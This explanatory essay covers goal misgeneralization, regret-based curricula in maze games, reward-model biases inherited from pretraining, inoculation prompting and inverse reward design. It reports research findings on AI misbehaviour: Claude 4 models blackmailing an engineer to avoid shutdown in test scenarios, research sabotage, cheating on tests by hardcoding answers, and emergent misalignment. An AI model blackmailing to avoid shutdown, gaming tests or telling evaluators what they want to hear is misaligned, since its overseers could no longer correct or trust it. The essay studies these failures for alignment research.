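A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than *C* short of the best possible score on the intended reward. These levels are the disambiguating cases in this setting, but they are defined only by whether pursuing the proxy can reduce the agent's intended reward, because that loss is what can lead training to discourage the pursuit. Suppose that a share α of levels are *C*-distinguishing in training and a larger share α′ are once the agent is in use, and that the rest are non-distinguishing.

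Ordinary training tries to maximize the average score over the training levels. It never does so perfectly, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider every policy whose average is within some tolerance ε of the best:

$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon$$

Here Λ is a mix of levels, and scores run from 0 to 1. Their first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy that meets this standard pursues the proxy as well as possible and falls more than α′*C* short of the best intended score after deployment.

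The proof uses a policy that always does what is best for the proxy and, wherever it can, does so in a way that loses intended reward. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 point on distinguishing levels. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, so the policy's average training loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance whenever α ≤ ε. After deployment, it loses more than *C* on a share α′ of levels.

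Suppose one training level in a thousand is distinguishing and training gets within 0.01 of the best average score. A mouse that always goes to the corner might score nothing on those rare levels and still be only 0.001 below the best average, well within the tolerance. If 90% of levels after deployment are distinguishing and *C* is 0.5, the same mouse loses more than 0.45 points per level on average. A developer who saw only its training average would have almost no reason to suspect a problem.

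The theorem shows that such a policy is acceptable under ordinary training, but it doesn't show that training will find it. A policy that always goes to the cheese would also be acceptable, and which one emerges depends on the network and the training method. Raising α above ε means this proof no longer applies, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

### Judging a policy by its worst level

The second theorem concerns a different objective. The *regret* of a policy on a level is the best possible score there minus the policy's own score:

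$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

*Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. Allowing the same tolerance, a policy is good enough if

$$\max_{\theta} G^{R}(\pi;\theta) \le \min_{\pi'}\max_{\theta} G^{R}(\pi';\theta) + \varepsilon$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that every policy meeting this standard scores within ε of the best possible score after deployment, for any mix of the levels that training could have used. If an agent can see the whole level, some policy plays every level perfectly, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy that meets the standard then has regret of at most ε on every level, which means its regret on any mix of levels is also at most ε. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 on some levels, so it falls far short of the standard.

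The result no longer depends on the share α. Only the worst level matters, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best on every possible mix of levels must meet the minimax regret standard.

The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see everything. Suppose a level has two identical doors, with cheese equally likely to be behind either, and the agent gets only one try. No policy can win more than half the time there, so some regret is unavoidable. The worst-case standard then permits the same amount of regret on easier levels, where the agent could have avoided it. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) proposes a method that first finds a policy with the lowest worst-case regret. The method then keeps that policy's behaviour on the levels that set the limit, reduces the worst regret on the others, and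 repeats this step on the remaining levels.

### Where ordinary training failed in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three small maze games.

| Game | Intended reward | Proxy | Levels in which they mostly agree | Levels in which they mostly differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere |
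| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key each | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The researchers varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. Ordinary training drew fresh levels at random from the training mix. In Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, agents pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough. Much longer training lowered that threshold only slightly.

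These thresholds are far higher than a system that reasoned by Bayes' rule would need. The reward in the games is never wrong, so a single reward for cheese away from the corner would rule out the hypothesis that the corner earns points. At α = 0.001, the system would have a 95% chance of meeting a level with cheese away from the corner within 3,000 levels. Yet agents that met one such level in every hundred still learned to go to the corner, because ignoring those levels lost them too little reward to change their behavior.

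### Training on the levels the agent handles badly

Developers could fix this by training more on distinguishing levels, but they don't know which levels those are. They can find them by searching for high regret, the gap between the best possible score and the policy's score. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is somewhere else. Searching for the lowest score would work less well, because every policy scores zero on a level where walls surround the cheese. Regret on that level is also zero, so a search for high regret skips it.

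Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, turned this into a practical method called robust prioritized level replay, or PLR⊥. It keeps a store of levels and repeats the following steps:

1. It decides at random whether to explore new levels or to practise stored ones.
2. When exploring, it draws new levels from the generator and has the agent play them without learning from them. It estimates the agent's regret on each and stores the levels with the highest estimates.
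3. When practising, it picks levels from the store, trains the agent on them and updates their regret estimates.

The original version of PLR also trained the agent on new, random levels, and Jiang and colleagues showed that this undermines the guarantee. If a share *p* of training uses stored levels and returns run from 0 to 1, they could guarantee only that worst-case regret is within 2(1 − *p*) of the best achievable. At *p* = 0.5 that margin is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1. Training only on stored levels removes the margin, provided that training reaches an equilibrium where neither the agent nor the choice of levels can improve, which may not happen in practice.

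PLR⊥ can't replay a distinguishing level until it has drawn one, and at α = 0.00001 it needs about 300,000 draws for a 95% chance of doing so. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder et al., 2022) adds a fourth step, in a method called ACCEL. After the agent trains on a level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to the level, such as adding or removing a wall, estimates the agent's regret on the result and keeps it if the estimate is high. One useful level can then lead to many more. ACCEL relies on similar levels having similar regret, which seems reasonable for walls but could fail where one small change alters the task completely.

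In the three maze games, both methods usually raised the proportion of distinguishing levels well above α. When distinguishing levels made up 1% of the underlying mix for Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method produced agents that went for the cheese, while ordinary training did not. The best combination, ACCEL given the exact highest possible score on each level, produced the intended behaviour in all three games at every positive α tested, down to one level in 100,000.

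At α = 0, the training mix contains no distinguishing levels. For their main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose edits that could never turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so neither method could find any at α = 0. In a separate test, they allowed edits that could, and ACCEL avoided goal misgeneralization even at α = 0 by creating distinguishing levels itself.

### When the regret estimates are wrong

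Exact knowledge of the best possible score is a luxury. The researchers could compute it because their mazes were simple enough to solve with a graph algorithm. For most tasks nobody knows the best score, so they also tried a substitute that developers could use more widely:

$$\hat{G}(\pi;\theta) = \text{highest return ever seen on } \theta - \text{current average return on } \theta$$

In Keys and Chests, this estimate made ACCEL perform worse than ordinary training, because it can't show that an agent is doing badly on a level until the agent has done well there at least once. On a level with ten keys and three chests, an agent busy collecting keys may never have opened more than one chest. If it now opens one every time, its estimated regret is zero, though it is missing two chests. Ordinary levels have ten chests, so lucky attempts are much more common and produce larger estimates. The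 search therefore moves towards the wrong levels, and ACCEL seems to have moved further than PLR⊥ because it can make more of them.

The problem is not limited to this game. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls misestimated regret a fundamental challenge for these methods, which can also mistakenly concentrate on levels where the agent does badly only because of randomness. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, studied mazes in which a locked door occasionally blocks the only route, so the agent must fetch a key first. Mazes with the route blocked are a very small fraction of random ones, and the usual regret estimates failed to pick them out. One common estimate gives high scores to levels where the agent does better than expected, which is almost the opposite of what a search for hard levels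 needs.

Mead and colleagues propose estimating regret from moments when the agent's prospects were good, whether or not it went on to succeed. Suppose an agent expects 0.2 points at the start of a level, finds the key by chance, expects 0.8, and then wanders off and scores nothing. If its expectations are accurate and actions have predictable results, at least 0.8 was achievable, so its regret at the start was at least 0.6.

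This estimate improved every regret-based method they tried. It gave the best results, especially in larger mazes, when combined with a generator that builds each maze as the agent explores it. An agent that overestimates how well it can do could make an impossible level look promising, so Mead and colleagues score any level the agent has never solved as zero. That rule could also discard a solvable level the agent has yet to solve, which is a problem if the disambiguating cases are among the hardest. Their experiments measured whether agents could solve mazes, not which goal they pursued, so we don't know whether the new estimate would fix the problem in Keys and Chests.

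### When the reward is wrong in the rare cases

Even with better estimates, the method would still assume that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. The assumption is safe in their games, because the program that runs the game detects when the mouse has reached the cheese. It is much less safe with human feedback, because labels alone can't reveal a systematic error on rare cases.

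Regret-based training amplifies whatever the reward encourages in rare cases, so it can do more damage than ordinary training if the reward is wrong in those cases. Suppose a developer rewards an AI system for passing tests, and one test suite in a thousand contains a typo that makes every correct program fail. Under ordinary training, a system that always writes correct programs loses at most 0.001 of its average score, and may never learn to do anything else. But its measured regret on the faulty suites is the maximum possible, because a program with the expected answers typed in would pass. A search for high regret would keep selecting those suites until the system learned to type in the answers.

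Feedback can fail to disambiguate intent even when it is correct throughout training. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI weather reporter that answers questions about station measurements, which its developers can check, and about things like sunshine, which they have no instrument to measure. One possible reporter says what it believes, and another says whatever its evaluators would judge to be true. As long as the evaluators are right, the two give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only on questions where the evaluators would be mistaken, and the evaluators can't label those questions correctly, so α is zero among correctly labeled cases.

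Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest reporter, even if all the feedback in training is correct. Such a strategy might still produce one. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that choose between equally capable systems by examining how they work inside.

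## What decides between interpretations when feedback does not?

Friedl and colleagues' two weather reporters earn the same reward, so something other than feedback determines which one training produces. In a system that follows Bayes' rule, the prior determines it. If the system starts with odds of 4 to 1 for "they want programs that pass the tests" over "they want programs that work", ordinary labels don't change those odds.

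A neural network's architecture, training procedure and earlier learning act as its prior, in place of an explicit list of probabilities. Langosco and colleagues' agent, which chose a yellow gem over a red line, had learned only from its game, so its preference for colour came from the network, the training procedure or details of the game. Language models draw on far more earlier learning, because they first go through *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict an enormous amount of text.

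Pretraining affects RLHF in two places. Developers usually make a reward model by taking a language model and training it on comparisons, and the policy also starts out as a language model. They usually penalize the policy for moving far from that starting point, and the ideal result of training with this penalty has a simple form. For two replies A and B to the same prompt,

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times e^{\eta\,(r(A) - r(B))}$$

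Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained one, and η sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. The equation has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If the starting model answers "Love" 60% of the time and "Freedom" 20% of the time, and the reward model scores both words equally, the trained model still answers "Love" three times as often as "Freedom".

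### "Love" and "Freedom"

Researchers had reward models score every entry in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, checked whether this was a fluke. They gave 54 versions of the question to ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst. They scored the answers using a dictionary, compiled by psychologists, of words about *agency*, meaning individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and *communion*, meaning relationships ("love", "friends").

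When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. These differences had medium effect sizes. On average, the ten top-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model. Both families therefore favoured communion words at the top of the list, but the Gemma-based models did so more strongly.

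The same split appears in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves give agency and communion words, including in the pretrained versions, which had no preference training. Christian and colleagues also used the equation above in reverse to calculate the reward that would have trained Gemma into Llama. Up to a constant, that reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for each word. They weighted it by how likely the models were to use the word at all, because otherwise junk words dominate the list. They then compared 21 pairs of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, with up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

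The researchers then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical settings and data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In runs on a second dataset, with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the models close together.

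Even 100,000 comparisons did not always remove the differences between reward models built on different language models. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's did, and at the largest data size it still differed from the other two. A striking gap also remained between Llama-based and Gemma-based models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method deliberately preserved the language model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

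Both models were trained on identical data, so the difference between them must come from what they started with. It likely lasted so long partly because few comparisons in these datasets concern love or freedom, which makes α tiny for this question. The experiment doesn't show which model is closer to what the raters wanted, and one-word answers are a narrow test.

### Falling back on pretraining

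Anthropic attributes a more serious failure to the same cause. In fictional test scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether safety training had accidentally encouraged the blackmail, whether the behaviour had spread from other training, or whether safety training had left a gap that pretraining filled. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Almost all of the safety training used ordinary chats, but in the tests the model acted on its own with tools such as email.

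Several results support them. The models misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if training had tied good conduct to the name. Further reinforcement learning made the models behave better, which would be surprising if this training were causing the problem. When the researchers trained a model on fictional stories about AIs behaving well, its rate of misbehaviour fell significantly, although the stories did not target blackmail. The researchers suspect that the model had learned what to expect of AIs partly from science fiction.

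### Can simplicity settle the matter?

Ng and Russell suggested using a tie-breaking rule to choose among rewards that fit the evidence. Occam's razor, the most popular such rule in science, favours the simplest explanation, which may not be the right account of what people want. For example, people want a program that works, but a full definition of "works" could run to many pages, while a few lines of code can check whether the program passes its tests.

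*What Values May an AI Learn?*, an online essay, makes a similar point about honesty using an imagined chatbot that learns from people's ratings and internally represents both what is true and what the user believes. It could learn to value text that matches its own beliefs or text that matches the user's. The two comparisons are about equally complex, but the second predicts ratings better because people sometimes reward falsehoods they believe. This chatbot learns its values from scratch, whereas today's language models start from human text, which the essay says is probably a significant part of why they are mostly nice. If so, they benefit from the particular content of their prior, not from a general preference for simplicity.

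The most general argument against relying on simplicity comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, habits and biases. A system that knows the person's policy π perfectly still has to find a pair for which

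$$p(R) = \pi$$

and many pairs qualify. Take someone who has just lost a game of chess:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the player |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the reward with ordinary human limitations | Winning | They wanted to win and played badly |
| Reverses the reward, then pursues it with the same limitations | Losing | They wanted to lose, but chose their moves as if trying to win |
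| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move they made, 0 for any other | They wanted to make exactly those moves |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move they made, 0 for any other | They wanted to avoid every move they made |
| Ignores the reward and makes these moves | 0 for everything | They wanted nothing |

All five pairs of planner and reward predict every move correctly. Varying the environment would show whether the mouse wanted cheese or water, but it can't distinguish these pairs, because they agree in every situation the person could face. Without assumptions about the planner, any reward remains possible. Whatever an AI system then does, its regret under some possible reward is at least half of the largest regret possible.

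To test whether simplicity helps, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity *K* of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Feeding the reward to the planner produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself: *K*(*p*,*R*) ≥ *K*(π) − *c*, for a small constant *c*.
2. A few lines of code can turn the policy into any of the last three pairs in the table, so their complexity is at most *K*(π) + *c*. They are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
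3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward takes very little code, so the "wanted to lose" pair is about as simple as the "wanted to win" pair.
4. The sensible pair is more complex than the last three, because it has to specify exactly how each human bias works. For example, in one study irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and seemed to matter more for chocolate than for wine.

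The first three steps are proved, given a suitable programming language, but the fourth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that judgments about what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person, so a sensible pair must contain choices that the policy doesn't determine.

Hypotheses that are "about as simple" as each other can also differ widely in probability. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability, so if the minus signs add ten bits, "wanted to win" would start out about 1,000 times as probable as "wanted to lose". The theorem doesn't guarantee that the difference favors "wanted to win", though, and if the fourth step is right, both pairs are less probable than "wanted nothing".

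The results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language that expresses the sensible pair in a single character, but they would already have to know that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as adding a minus sign take little code.

Armstrong and Mindermann also answer several proposed repairs. Counting running time as well as length would not rule out the "wanted nothing" pair, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring a simple reward or a simple planner would not rule out the last three pairs, which each have one or the other. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three, but someone could use one of them in some situations and another in the rest, dividing the complexity between planner and reward however they liked. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that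 such a mixture might not be the simplest pair left, but they see no reason to think that the sensible pair would be simpler.

People often work out what others want, and often agree about it, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can do so only because they share *normative assumptions*. These are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and observation alone cannot supply them. The methods described so far have such assumptions built in. For example, Jeon and colleagues' formula assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones. With a negative β, the same choices would support the opposite reward. For the same reason, labels alone couldn't show whether raters were right 60% of the time about one reward or wrong 60% of the time about its opposite.

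When behaviour fits several interpretations, examining the decision process behind it might help to choose between them. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand, Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he seems confident. Both explanations fit the call but involve different calculations. To tell which calculation Alice made, an observer would have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner.

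### Reasons as evidence

People can also say why they chose something, and a stated reason can separate hypotheses even when the choice doesn't. Suppose people who want working programs add the comment "this one would handle new inputs" to 20% of their choices, and people who only want the tests to pass add it to 2%. One such comment multiplies the odds that the person wants working programs by 10, slightly more than the disambiguating label in the earlier example, even if the two programs were an ordinary pair. But the system has to assume that people's reasons are usually sincere, which is another assumption their choices can't confirm.

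Kutasov and colleagues compared examples with and without reasons. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios resembling their tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well. This cut its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but in the second it was more likely to explain its decision in terms of its values. Training on the second set cut the rate to about 3%.

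Thousands of similar stories in which an AI refuses to sabotage a rival system fit "don't do this in stories like these" and "be honest and respect people's decisions" equally well. The explanations in the responses favour the second reading. They may not be the only difference between the datasets, since the added instruction could have improved the responses in other ways.

A third dataset provides stronger evidence that the principle was what carried over. In it, a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Its examples looked much less like the tests, yet training on them produced the same improvement as the largest set of test-like examples, with 28 times less text. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

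According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), the constitution it uses to train Claude replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. One instruction is not to undermine appropriate human oversight, and the stated reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. The instruction alone leaves it unclear whether Claude may delete a log that nobody seems to read. The reason suggests that it shouldn't, because people might need that log to find a flaw.

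When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They did not separate the effect of the reasons from that of reading more about good conduct. The trained models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they had not fully adopted the character in the documents. Written guidance can also be ambiguous. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, found thousands of contradictions and unclear passages in one such document.

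OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, another on as many about AIs that choose badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason on mathematics and coding problems, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the model that had read about good AIs did best and the one that had read about bad AIs did worst. In more realistic conversations and tasks, these two models showed no consistent difference, and on one benchmark the model that had read about bad AIs behaved better.

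The two companies used different documents. Anthropic also followed its documents with training that included safety data, while OpenAI deliberately left safety training out. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Documents may work mainly by changing what a model learns from later safety training, in which case OpenAI's experiment would have missed most of their effect.

### The same examples with different explanations

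Other experiments keep the training examples the same and change only the explanation that comes with them. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any explanation, the model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for testing, the resulting model almost always answered in English, though often still in capitals. When the added line was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without them.

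Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, applied the idea to three kinds of ambiguous data:

| What every training example had in common | Unwanted lesson | What the added instruction did |
|---|---|---|
| Users who proposed an answer were right | Agree with the user | Most instructions asserting that the user was right reduced agreement with wrong answers |
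| Restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance were positive, and the rest were not | Score reviews by whether they mention ambiance | The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy that the pattern had cost |
| Programs had the test's expected answer typed in | Cheat on tests | Two of four instructions made the model write more correct programs than before training |

Asking for cheating reduces it, perhaps because the example then has another explanation. A typed-in answer normally counts as evidence that the model should cheat in general. But if the instruction asks for a typed-in answer, an honest but obedient programmer would write one too, so the example no longer favours general cheating. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that the instruction makes the example less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change its overall behaviour. Irrelevant instructions worked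 poorly in both papers, which supports this explanation.

The method is sensitive to wording. Wichers and colleagues found that telling the model to "behave" as if the user's answer were right worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. Developers also have to know the unwanted lesson in advance to write the instruction, so the method is useful only against rival hypotheses they have already thought of.

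The unwanted lesson also may not disappear. Tan and colleagues and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in general. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training nearly eliminated this in ordinary tests. But some other instructions brought it back, including harmless ones such as "You write secure code". The model may have learned to misbehave only in certain contexts, which ordinary tests could easily miss.

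Experiments on emergent misalignment also show how much the prior contributes. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) identified the patterns of internal activity that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one in a version of Qwen that had received no harmful training. Blocking these patterns during harmful training cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers broadly misaligned. The training seems to have drawn on a character the model could already represent. However, blocking the patterns also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the intervention was not very selective.

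Nadaf also trained the model on the same insecure code with and without an explanation that the code was for teaching. Earlier research had found that such an explanation largely prevents emergent misalignment. Here, the first training step pushed the model slightly less towards misaligned answers when the explanation was included, but the model's eventual behaviour didn't improve. After training with the explanation, 4.5% to 8% of answers were misaligned, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% after training without it.

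How well an explanation works may depend on the strength of the prior it has to overcome. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave a Llama model coding problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating. It learned to cheat and became more misaligned in general. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the wider misalignment. The researchers also tried to teach this before the coding training, using 56,000 documents that described cheating on tests as a way to help developers find flaws. The model came to describe cheating favourably and defended that view in debate. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

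Documents did work when they taught the model a connection it didn't already have. One model read 19,000 documents saying that AIs that cheat on tests prefer to judge actions by their consequences. When it then learned to cheat, it also began to reason that way about ethics. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked cheating with bad character, and that 200 million tokens of documents were too few to undo a link learned from hundreds of billions of tokens or more. This explanation is tentative because they tested only one model and one set of problems. But a developer who had only asked the model about cheating would have concluded that the documents meant to undo the link had worked.

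## How should a system read a goal that was written with only familiar cases in mind?

People usually write rewards with particular situations in mind and choose numbers that produce good behaviour there. In other situations the same numbers may mean very little, even though they make a written reward look like the most explicit feedback a person can give. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a system treat a written reward as evidence about the intended reward, and interpret it in light of the environments the reward's designer was considering.

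In their running example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects it to meet only dirt paths and lawns, so she never thinks about lava. If the robot encounters lava and takes her reward literally, it may drive in. Yet a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in every place Alice considered. The robot therefore has no reason to favour the reward she wrote over the one with the penalty.

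### Inferring the intended reward from the written one

In the *reward design problem*, Alice has an intended reward, an environment *M̃* that she has in mind, a set of proxy rewards she could write, and a model of how the robot will behave under each proxy. She tries to pick the proxy that produces the best behaviour as judged by the intended reward. In *inverse reward design*, the robot is given everything except the intended reward, including Alice's chosen proxy, and tries to infer the intended reward.

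Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use rewards that are weighted sums. If φ(ξ) lists the features of a course of action ξ, such as how many squares of dirt and grass it crosses, its reward is *w*ᵀφ(ξ), where *w* holds the weight for each feature. The chance that Alice writes weights *w̃* when she intends *w*\* is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right)$$

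Here φ̃ is the average feature count the robot would collect in *M̃* if it followed *w̃*. The equation is Jeon and colleagues' formula for human choices, with possible written rewards as the options. The numbers Alice writes matter only through the behaviour they cause in the environment she has in mind, and β measures how good she is at choosing them.

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top} \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top} \tilde\phi_{v}\right) dv$$

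The *normalizing constant* *Z̃*(*w*) adds up the same quantity for every reward *v* that Alice could have written. It differs between hypotheses, so the robot can't leave it out.

### A map without lava

Suppose Alice has one map in mind, with two routes to the target. One crosses three squares of grass, and the other goes around the lawn on five squares of dirt. Each dirt square is worth −1 point. The robot doesn't know whether Alice intends each grass square to be worth −1 or −3, or whether she intends lava to be worth −10, 0 or +10. That makes six hypotheses, which start out equally likely, and Alice could write any of them as her reward. She writes −3 for grass and 0 for lava, which sends the robot around the lawn. Let β be 1, and assume the robot always takes the best route.

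| Intended weight on grass | Score for crossing the lawn | Score for going around | Chance that Alice writes a reward that leads around |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | −5 | 12% |
| −3 | −9 | −5 | 98% |

Alice's choice multiplies the odds in favour of −3 by about 8.2, which raises its probability from 50% to 89%. This increase comes entirely from the normalizing constant. Going around scores −5 under both hypotheses, so they differ only in how they score the other route, which the constant takes into account. The constant also stops the inference from favouring a reward merely because it gives everything a high score.

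Neither route contains lava, so the lava weight multiplies zero in every total, including those inside *Z̃*. Weights of −10, 0 and +10 all fit Alice's choice equally well, so the posterior on lava equals the prior, at one third each, and the 0 she wrote has no effect on it. If the map had included a lava shortcut and her reward had sent the robot through it, the same 0 would have been good evidence that she didn't mind lava.

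On a new map, the direct route has two squares of dirt and one of lava, while the detour has six squares of dirt and scores −6. The direct route scores −12, −2 or +8, depending on the lava weight. The average is −2, so a robot that maximized its average score would still cross the lava. In their experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot judge each plan by its worst score across a sample of reward functions from the posterior, which favours the detour.

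### Approximating the normalizing constant

The sum is easy to compute with six possible rewards. But realistic sets of rewards are enormous or infinite, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each reward to find out how it would behave under it. So Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations.

One is to sample a limited number of rewards, plan once for each, and add up the results:

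$$\hat Z(w) = \exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_w\right) + \sum_{i} \exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_i\right)$$

Each φᵢ is the feature count from following one sampled reward. The first term is for the candidate *w* itself, which they found helpful to include. (The paper prints that term without the exponential, apparently by mistake.)

The other approximation adds up over courses of action instead of rewards:

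$$Z(w) = \left(\int \exp\left(w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\right) d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under Alice's reward, then infers a reward as if it had watched β demonstrations of that behaviour. The more it trusts her as a designer, the larger β is. A written reward interpreted this way has the same blind spots as demonstrations in the same environment.

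In the lawn example, the approximations agree because three of the six rewards lead to each route. If five of the six led around the lawn, Alice could easily have written one of them without meaning much by it, so her choice should move the odds by a factor of only 2.5. Sampling rewards would capture this, but summing over courses of action would leave the factor at 8.2.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. Test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured how often the robot entered lava on the test maps, in four versions of the task:

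| Version | What the robot senses | How a literal reading can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | The written weight on lava is arbitrary |
| Two sensors | Two separate reports of whether a square is dirt, grass or target | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw readings | 50 numbers per square and no lava indicator | Weights fitted to the three familiar terrains give lava an arbitrary score |
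| Classifier | The same 50 numbers, which a classifier turns into "dirt", "grass" or "target" before the reward applies | The classifier may label lava as the target |

The version with two sensors models reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its reward. On the training maps the sensors always agree, so a reward based on either sensor explains the designer's choice. A literal robot follows whichever sensor the written reward uses, and may head for lava that looks like the target. The robot that used inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors recognized. It reliably avoided lava in these first two versions.

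The robot also avoided lava in the raw-readings version, although neither it nor the designer had any concept of lava. The simulated designer took 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, and fitted 50 weights that scored them at about 0.1, −0.2 and 1. Many other sets of weights would have led to the same behaviour on the training maps. Lava produces a combination of readings that no familiar terrain does, so those sets of weights give it very different scores, and a cautious robot therefore avoids it.

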